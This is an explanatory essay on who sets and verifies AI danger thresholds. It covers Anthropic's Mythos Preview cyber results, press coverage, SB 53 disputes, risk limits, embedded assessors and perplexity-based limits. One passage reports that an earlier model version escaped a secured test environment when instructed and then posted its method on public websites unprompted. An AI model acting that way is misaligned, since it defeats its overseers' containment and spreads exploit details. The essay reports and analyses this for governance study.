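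He thinks a threshold motivates people best when the goal is ambitious but achievable. He compares this to a five-kilometer run, in which someone trying to beat a personal record will run faster than someone trying to beat the world record. The jailbreak goal turned out to be achievable. The goals for the next safety level looked so distant that staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon. This is a good reason to set intermediate goals, but a company that chooses only goals it can achieve may still fall far short of making its models safe.

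Anthropic's policy may have influenced other companies too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example. Some also built classifiers against biological weapons. But these companies faced many of the same risks and the same public pressure, so they might have acted anyway.

The classifiers exist, but the only evidence that the threshold led Anthropic to build them comes from the company and its staff. Outsiders could test the claim by comparing how well the company's models resist jailbreaks on topics the standard covers and on equally dangerous topics it doesn't. If resistance improved much more on the covered topics after 2023, and rivals without such a standard showed no similar gap, it would be hard to explain the difference without the threshold.

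## How declared thresholds are reported and whether they are believed

Most people learn that an AI model is dangerous from news reports, which have little room to describe test conditions. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company instead gave it to selected organizations, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, so they could look for flaws in their own software.

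### From the system card to the headline

No threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required this decision. The framework has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic concluded in the same report that catastrophic risks, as the framework defines them, remained low.

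Business Insider's headline was *Anthropic says its latest AI model is too powerful for public release* (Griffiths, 2026). This summarizes the decision fairly, but it suggests that Anthropic had set a level of power above which it would not release a model. In an online discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, people disagreed about the footnote. Some took it to mean that the framework had failed to stop a dangerous release, and others that Anthropic was only saying the danger was a specific one. Both readings can be true, because the framework did not cover the danger that led Anthropic to hold the model back.

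The most widely repeated number, "thousands" of serious flaws, comes from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Anthropic's security researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026). They wrote that they could not be certain how severe the flaws were. Outside contractors had checked 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them. The researchers estimated that, if this rate held for the rest, there were more than a thousand critical flaws. But they normally sent the most severe-looking flaws for human checking first, so the 198 may not have been typical.

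Outsiders could check very little of this at the time, because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. For some of the flaws, Carlini and colleagues published hashes, short codes computed from a document that can later be used to prove the document hasn't been altered. They promised to release the documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the software's maker. Anthropic's main announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), cites the "thousands" but doesn't mention the 198 checked reports. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile blog post, complained that the 244-page system card gives no count of the flaws.

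Other people dropped more qualifiers when they retold the story. The table compares Anthropic's wording with the Business Insider headline, Scientific American's article *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, and a summary in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* from CSIS, a policy institute in Washington.

| What Anthropic wrote | How others put it | What was lost |
|---|---|---|
| In its own tests, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser "when directed by a user to do so". | CSIS: The model "autonomously identified and exploited" such flaws. | Anthropic did the measuring, and somebody had to ask the model. |
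| The model found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. | Scientific American: It found critical faults in every widely used operating system and browser. | Experts had checked the severity of only 198 reports. |
| An earlier version got out of a secured test computer after a simulated user told it to try. | Business Insider: It "broke containment during testing". | The instruction, and the fact that this was an earlier version. |

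"Autonomously" is roughly accurate, since the model found almost all the flaws without help after the first request. The headline about containment left out both alarming and reassuring details. After escaping and emailing the researcher, as instructed, the model also posted details of its method, unprompted, on several obscure public websites. It did not gain access to its own weights, which it would have needed to run independently of Anthropic.

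Test conditions are even easier to leave out when results are reported. In one experiment, Mythos Preview turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's previous best model did so only twice in several hundred attempts. The system card explains that the test left out the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, and that almost every success relied on the same two flaws. When the researchers removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. The comparison therefore shows a real improvement, but it doesn't show that the model could break into an ordinary copy of Firefox 181 times.

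### What outsiders found

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, provided an early outside check. The institute found that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and because there were so few attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate is wide, from about 7 to 65 percent.

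The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the test to a soccer forward scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Scientific American reported both the limitation and the comparison in the body of its article.

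In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two abilities that the announcement had combined, finding a flaw in software and developing an exploit, which means working out how to use a known flaw in an attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploit development, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

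Some skeptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests and that its launch had not caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI gives two reasons for the similar results. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April, and other tests were too easy for both models to show a difference. One of the more reassuring results also depended on the version. In the AI Security Institute's first report, Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulated attack, on industrial equipment, but the April version later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

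The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so companies were also searching much harder. If the number of flaws found rises in proportion to effort, searching 3.6 times as hard with the old tools would have produced the May increase.

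A better comparison is what the model could find after other AI tools had already searched the same code. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly used several such tools before trying Mythos Preview. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. One program can't settle whether the model is better, especially a program with so few flaws left to find. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model didn't find any new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably came mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

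The most widely repeated number, the thousands of flaws, therefore described the model's ability to find flaws, where the evidence of a leap was weaker. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in May 2026, in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, that they had been most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. A count of exploits, reported with the test conditions, would have been a better headline number.

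Some commentators distrusted the whole announcement. A skeptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* did not doubt some of the results but found it unclear what role people had played in them. The podcast host Rob Wiblin made an alarmed video about the model a few days after its announcement, but later, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put the chance that people had exaggerated at 50/50. The later evidence supports Anthropic's caution with the model better than it supports everything people said about it.

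### Whether declarations move governments and rivals

In February 2026, six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic conceded that its thresholds had mostly failed to persuade others to act, although there had been "some of this effect". It did count it as a success that laws in California, New York and the EU now make AI companies publish safety frameworks. Those laws spread the practice of setting thresholds, but they don't show that any government acted because a model had crossed one.

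Mythos Preview got a faster response. German banks consulted the authorities, and the Bank of England said that testing of AI risks had intensified. By early May the White House was considering safety reviews of new models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said models should be released only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The White House backed away from this idea within 48 hours of raising it (Bailey, *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready*, 2026). Later in May, President Trump canceled a stricter order because he thought it could hurt American competitiveness.

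On June 2, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Trump signed a narrower order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It calls for a classified process to test models' hacking abilities and decide which are "covered frontier models". Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency makes that decision. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, and the order rules out using this part of it to create a mandatory license. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), the presidential adviser David Sacks secured the voluntary framework and the 30-day limit.

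Anthropic's declaration was probably not the only cause. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said that government testing was already being planned before Mythos Preview. But the final order focuses on hacking, which suggests that the model at least influenced its content. Anthropic had also been discussing the model's abilities with American officials. The model got their attention because it could break into software they used, not because Anthropic found that it had reached a level in its policy. An official can understand a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system without knowing how Anthropic defines "significant" help.

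The effect on rivals is harder to see. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 and started Daybreak, a program that added to the spending on finding flaws. OpenAI's later limits on Astra's cybersecurity features resembled Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview. OpenAI may have been copying Anthropic, but it also had to respond to the Hugging Face break-in.

Warnings like Anthropic's can also look like advertising. The Global Story's *Mythos* (2026), a BBC podcast episode, asked whether the company was acting responsibly or making a carefully planned publicity move. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised two American presidents, called the announcement a public relations success, if nothing else. He also noted that security companies have reason to stress the worst outcomes of a new development. These motives make outside measurements more valuable, though the warnings may still be true.

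### Grades and broken promises

Outsiders can also check whether a company's safety framework is good and whether the company follows it. In 2024 Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of GovAI proposed a rubric for grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria. Two criteria concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if followed, and three concern whether the company is likely to follow it. The last two, transparency and external scrutiny, concern whether outsiders can judge either of these.

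The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade the companies overall, with safety frameworks as one of six areas. In its July 2025 index, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a similar disaster. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, which is a reason to look at the individual indicators as well as the grades.

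A 2025 study led by Jennifer Wang graded 16 companies on promises they had made to the White House, most of them in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, 11 of the 16 scored zero. The grades relied on public information, so a company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it would also have scored zero. All such grades partly measure how much a company publishes, which is a bigger problem for judging how safe the company is than for judging whether outsiders have grounds to trust it.

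Anthropic tested that trust in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause. What happened with Mythos Preview six weeks later could support both critics such as Zvi Mowshowitz and reluctant defenders such as Williams and Freund. Anthropic gave up the income from a general release though no rule required it to, which suggests that its caution did not depend on the old commitment. But without a rule, Anthropic could also end the restrictions whenever it chose. By October it was offering later Mythos models to qualifying security professionals through a program with three levels of access. That may have been reasonable, but outsiders had no published standard to judge it by.

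In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that people have a negative view of AI but did not think that warnings about its risks were the main cause. He called the problem "a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry that had developed over decades. If he is right, a more accurate headline about the next dangerous model would reduce public distrust only a little.

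### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Outsiders can give a company a bad grade, and under California's SB 53 they can also accuse it of breaking the law. The law requires large AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it prohibits misleading statements about whether they have done so. The first public dispute over this duty began about a month after the law took effect.

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) rated it High for biology but not for AI self-improvement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that it was also the first model the company had rated High for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and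 therefore California law.

The dispute was over when OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against a misaligned model, which might deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model with High cybersecurity capability, and said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

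The two readings give different answers only for a model with High cybersecurity capability and no long-range autonomy, which is how OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex. The company said the model "did not demonstrate" such autonomy in proxy tests and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already scored highest in tests of autonomous work.

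Even on OpenAI's reading of the rule, its finding on autonomy looks less cautious than some of its others. In biology, and later with Astra's hacking abilities, the company treated a model as having reached a threshold when it could not rule this out. For autonomy, it treated the model as below the threshold because the model had not been shown to reach it, although the tests were only proxies. Under the approach it used for Astra, OpenAI would have needed either stronger evidence that the model lacked autonomy or the extra safeguards.

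Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework was unambiguous. He said OpenAI seemed to be claiming ambiguity when it should have either admitted that it had not followed its plan or updated the plan before the release. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Penalties for any violation could run into millions of dollars, depending on how serious it was and how long it lasted.

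### How a company's own rule can bind it

SB 53 holds a company to the version of its framework in force when it acts, even though the company wrote the framework and may rewrite it. The company can lower a threshold's requirements for its next model, but it can't use the new wording to excuse what it did with the last one. If it materially changes the framework, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Privacy policies work similarly in the United States, where companies largely choose what to promise about their customers' data, but regulators can punish them for breaking the promise.

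The timing of OpenAI's clarification therefore matters. If the company had put the words "in conjunction with" in its framework before releasing the model, critics could have called the rule weak, but they would have struggled to accuse OpenAI of breaking it. Because the clarification appeared in the model's own safety report, it could be read either as explaining what the rule had always meant or as changing the rule in time for the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, found the possible violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. As he describes it, a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, change it as needed, and neither violate it nor lie about it.

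Enforcement could make companies keep their promises more carefully but also write them more vaguely. Before SB 53, a company that broke a precise promise risked little more than embarrassment. Now it can also be fined, while a vague promise leaves it room to argue that it complied. Contract law has a partial remedy for vague wording, since courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it. If regulators read safety frameworks that way, OpenAI's admission that its wording was ambiguous would have counted against it, and companies would have a reason to write clearer thresholds.

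## Who else could set the line

A regulator that fines a company for breaking its own safety framework is still enforcing thresholds the company wrote. Other proposals would give outsiders some of the four powers: writing the threshold, running the test, declaring the result and changing the threshold later. Four approaches would divide these powers as follows.

| | Writes the threshold | Runs the tests | Declares the result | Rewrites the threshold |
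|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal limit on the probability of harm** | Regulator | Company, unless the law says otherwise | Depends on the law | Regulator |
| **EU Code of Practice, drafted by experts** | Company, following the Code's rules | Mostly the company | Company | Company |
| **Assessors inside the company** | Company | Company and assessors | Company, though assessors can publish their own view | Company |
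| **Limit shared among companies** | Companies together | Not settled | Not settled | Companies together |

### A legal limit on the probability of harm

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discuss limits on the probability of a harm of a given size. A regulator might decide, for example, that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. People who set a risk limit state how much danger they are accepting, which they don't do when they set a capability threshold.

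Other industries use such limits. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a plant unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, and considers a risk below 1 in a million "broadly acceptable".

Koessler and colleagues think risk limits are more principled than capability thresholds. If a limit is fixed before testing, a company has less room to decide afterwards that whatever it found is acceptable. The same limit can cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, so money for safety can go where it prevents the most harm. A risk limit also doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, so a company can switch to better ones as they appear. But whoever sets the limit has to decide how to weigh harms against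 benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty. These are decisions about what society will tolerate, so Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to make them.

The risk is hard to estimate. Aviation engineers can estimate tiny probabilities because they can test parts separately. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, a tenth of the target rate. Nobody has failure rates for terrorists, who also change their plans when a safeguard stops them.

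Suppose a regulator applies the stricter British figure to biological attacks carried out with a model's help, in a country of 100 million people. A risk of 1 in a million per person comes to 100 expected deaths a year. Let N be the number of attempted attacks a year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, and D the number of deaths in a successful attack. If every attacker uses the model, and it multiplies the chance of success by u, it causes N × p × D × (u − 1) extra deaths a year on average. Setting this equal to 100 gives the highest acceptable uplift:

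u = 1 + 100 / (N × p × D)

The regulator's best guesses might be 10 attempts a year, a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and 10,000 deaths. A model would then cross the capability threshold if it doubled the attacker's chance of success. All three guesses are invented, and the table shows what happens if they are wrong.

| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Deaths per attack | Highest acceptable uplift |
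|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guesses | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 2 |
| Ten times as many attempts | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| One-tenth as many attempts | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 11 |
| All three ten times higher | 100 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 1.001 |
| All three ten times lower | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,001 |

The fourth row is unrealistic because it implies a successful attack every year even without AI, and because the three guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose each guess has a 90 percent chance of being right to within a factor of ten, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The 90 percent range for the threshold still runs from about 1.02 to 55. A good textbook might exceed a threshold of 1.02, while almost no model would exceed 55. Even a small trial could measure a model's uplift more precisely than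 this calculation can determine how much uplift to allow.

The uncertainty also affects the permitted increase more than the regulator's choice of limit does. The two British figures are 100 times apart, but the uncertain guesses change the permitted increase by a factor of almost 3,000. A company that wanted a lenient threshold could therefore get one by adjusting the guesses, without changing the official limit. Halving the estimated number of attempts, for instance, would double the increase its model was allowed to cause. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk limits may encourage artificially low estimates in this way.

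They therefore recommend using risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds. That seems right while the estimates are this poor. The calculation is still worth doing, because a company that publishes its guesses gives other people something specific to dispute. In 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to say which risks they would consider intolerable, but the promise let them define these by capability without stating a probability.

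### Expert panels and the EU Code of Practice

A panel could write danger thresholds much as an Angoff panel recommends a pass mark. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked specialists who should write such thresholds and how. The researchers, from GovAI, Oxford and the OECD (an organization of mostly wealthy countries), invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. Of the 379 invited, 166 took part in September and October 2024, rating up to 98 statements on a five-point agreement scale. The researchers also held a public consultation.

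The experts generally agreed that several kinds of stakeholder should set thresholds together, rather than companies or governments alone. They wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce. They also thought conflicts of interest could affect the process, and companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. Most wanted companies to announce publicly when a model crosses one.

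They agreed much less about the thresholds themselves. They reached no consensus on how to justify a particular threshold, how many levels there should be, or what a company should do after crossing one, beyond telling people. They were also divided about compute thresholds, although they widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. A real panel might therefore agree quickly on who should take part but struggle to choose a threshold.

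The results deserve some caution because at most 128 people, about a third of those invited, answered any one of the questions about who should set thresholds. Members of an international policy network may also favor committees more than other people do. Schuett and colleagues never asked directly whether thresholds are a good idea. They acknowledge that the survey may have implied that thresholds are, though some participants raised doubts anyway.

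The EU has already tried something like a panel. After consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups, independent experts drafted its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which was published in July 2025. Companies can sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. But the experts left the choice of danger thresholds to the companies. Each company has to define its own "risk tiers" for each type of systemic risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a level the model has not yet reached. The company also has to explain how it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin.

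OpenAI uses this freedom in its Frontier Governance Framework, which defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, for loss of control, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top cyber tier repeats the wording of OpenAI's Critical threshold, including the undefined "many" systems. The loss-of-control tiers are mostly "exploratory". OpenAI has not worked out comparable tiers for harmful manipulation, which it thinks it can control better by monitoring how people use a model after release.

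OpenAI won't deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but its rule for accepting risk doesn't define those levels as probabilities. The company says it estimates both the probability and the severity of harm for every category except manipulation, so it could presumably publish the probability it would accept. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. A regulator can use this record to check later whether any of those conditions have occurred.

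The Code requires companies to write thresholds and defend them, which most of the world does not. It also lets two companies comply with different thresholds for the same danger, so the Commission's small evaluation unit has to understand each company's tiers before it can judge whether any are too lenient. A panel that wrote one set of tiers for everyone would spare the unit this work, but it would need test results that companies now keep private and would have to update the tiers as quickly as companies do.

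### Assessors inside the companies

Outside organizations have recently gained much better access to the companies' evidence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish.

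In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* agreements with four organizations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop ways to study what happens inside a model. They work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These assessors can all run tests and say publicly whether they agree with a company's determination, as METR did when it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the AI research threshold. But their disagreement doesn't trigger any safeguards, and they can't set a threshold or stop the company from changing one.

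Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. The comparison fits their access but not their authority, because a bank examiner works for a government agency that can order the bank to change its practices, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

Assessors can't properly check a determination without the full test results and enough time to run their own tests before the company decides. A report that appears two months after a release can't affect that release. Readers also need enough evidence to check the assessors. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's study of its AI research, so readers had to trust METR's judgment about material they could not see.

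An assessor may also hesitate to criticize a company that could withdraw its access. Guaranteeing access for a fixed term would help. METR's work at both companies lets it compare them, but relying heavily on one assessor means that a mistake in its methods could affect its conclusions about both.

A company could let assessors declare milestones even without a new law. It would only have to promise in its safety framework to apply the stricter safeguards whenever the assessors could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. California could then enforce that promise under SB 53.

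### How perplexity works

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. To test it, researchers give it new text and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If the probabilities for three tokens are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.5.

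Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which would be 1.39 and 0.92 for these two models. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives scores of about 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for more recent models. If these are natural logarithms too, GPT-3.5 was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the recent models among fewer than about 2.2.

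The scores come from 13 models that OpenAI tested on some of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the acceleration might be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

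### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would commit not to cross a limit based on perplexity and other measurements until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. The companies would then agree on the next limit.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" to appear when the score falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, although he doesn't know what they will be. A model at 0.76 would need about four and a half months to reach 0.70 at the recent pace, compared with almost three years at the earlier pace. But Pachocki didn't propose 0.70, or any other number, as the first limit.

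Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in a post on November 30. They wanted companies to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the post didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't.

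A perplexity limit wouldn't become outdated the way a training compute threshold does, because a more efficient training method gives a model better perplexity for the same number of FLOP. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits.

But perplexity measures only pretraining, and much of the recent progress has come from later stages. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, mostly because of reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit would not have distinguished them. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also scored similarly on this measure, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

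Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. If one model treats the word as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the other splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, its perplexity is 4. An unadjusted limit would restrict the second company sooner, although its model is no better at prediction. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and they are right, because researchers can measure the loss per character of text.

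Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Because it gives Z a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite. A company could cheat more subtly by teaching its model to give one common token a probability of one in a million instead of one half. If that token made up 1 percent of the test, the score would rise by about 0.13, and the model would appear to have lost ten months of progress at the recent pace. Larsen and colleagues think outside auditors could catch obvious tricks, but it may be unclear whether some unusual training methods count as cheating.

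A limit on finished models also leaves companies free to keep improving their training methods. If they later abandoned the limit, or if someone stole the methods, models could improve suddenly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He praised loss as a research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to Lorica's summary of those drawbacks, companies might spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, and they would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems.

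The milestone for moving past a limit also needs a threshold. Somebody has to decide how many of a model's deceptions a new monitor must catch, and in what kind of test. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman doubted that anyone would soon find strong evidence that it was safe to continue. If he is right, the companies would face a long pause or strong pressure to accept a weak monitor.

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still favor the proposal. They think almost any slowdown would help if a reasonable third party judges whether companies comply. They also think companies could improve the rule after seeing how people exploit it. This is persuasive if the limit is a first step, but less so if companies treat it as enough and stop looking for better ones. Larsen and colleagues think that effect would probably be smaller than the benefit of having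 any real standard.

### Amodei's proposal for legislation

In the November essay in which he opposed a general pause, Dario Amodei proposed a law requiring frontier companies to assess the risks of their models, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. The law would also let the government block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

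| | OpenAI's common limits | Amodei's legislation |
|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | Companies, by agreement | Legislators and the government |
| **Main evidence** | Perplexity and other measurements | Risk assessments and outside tests |
| **What companies must do** | Stay below a limit until monitoring improves | Wait before using a much stronger model in AI development, and stop training that the government blocks |
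| **Enforcement** | Not specified | Law |

The waiting period doesn't require an estimate of how dangerous a model is, which avoids much of the trouble with the other approaches. But somebody still has to define "much stronger", and a company that wanted to avoid the wait could release several smaller improvements instead of one large one. Two or three months is enough for automated tests and attempts to break the safeguards, but too short for a six-month laboratory study. Larsen and colleagues also point out that such delays leave companies with stronger models that aren't yet in use, so progress can jump when the delay ends. Stein-Perlman nevertheless preferred delays to a limit on perplexity, and preferred a cap on compute to both.

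The power to block training would be harder to use, because the government would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. It could use forecasts based on perplexity or tests of the previous model, but both can miss a sudden jump in ability. Officials would also depend on companies for most of their evidence unless the government hired enough experts of its own.

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. Anthropic could afford risk assessments more easily than a start-up could. Limiting the law to frontier companies would partly answer this objection, but legislators would then need a threshold to define a frontier company. The companies closest to that threshold would have the strongest reason to argue over where to set it.
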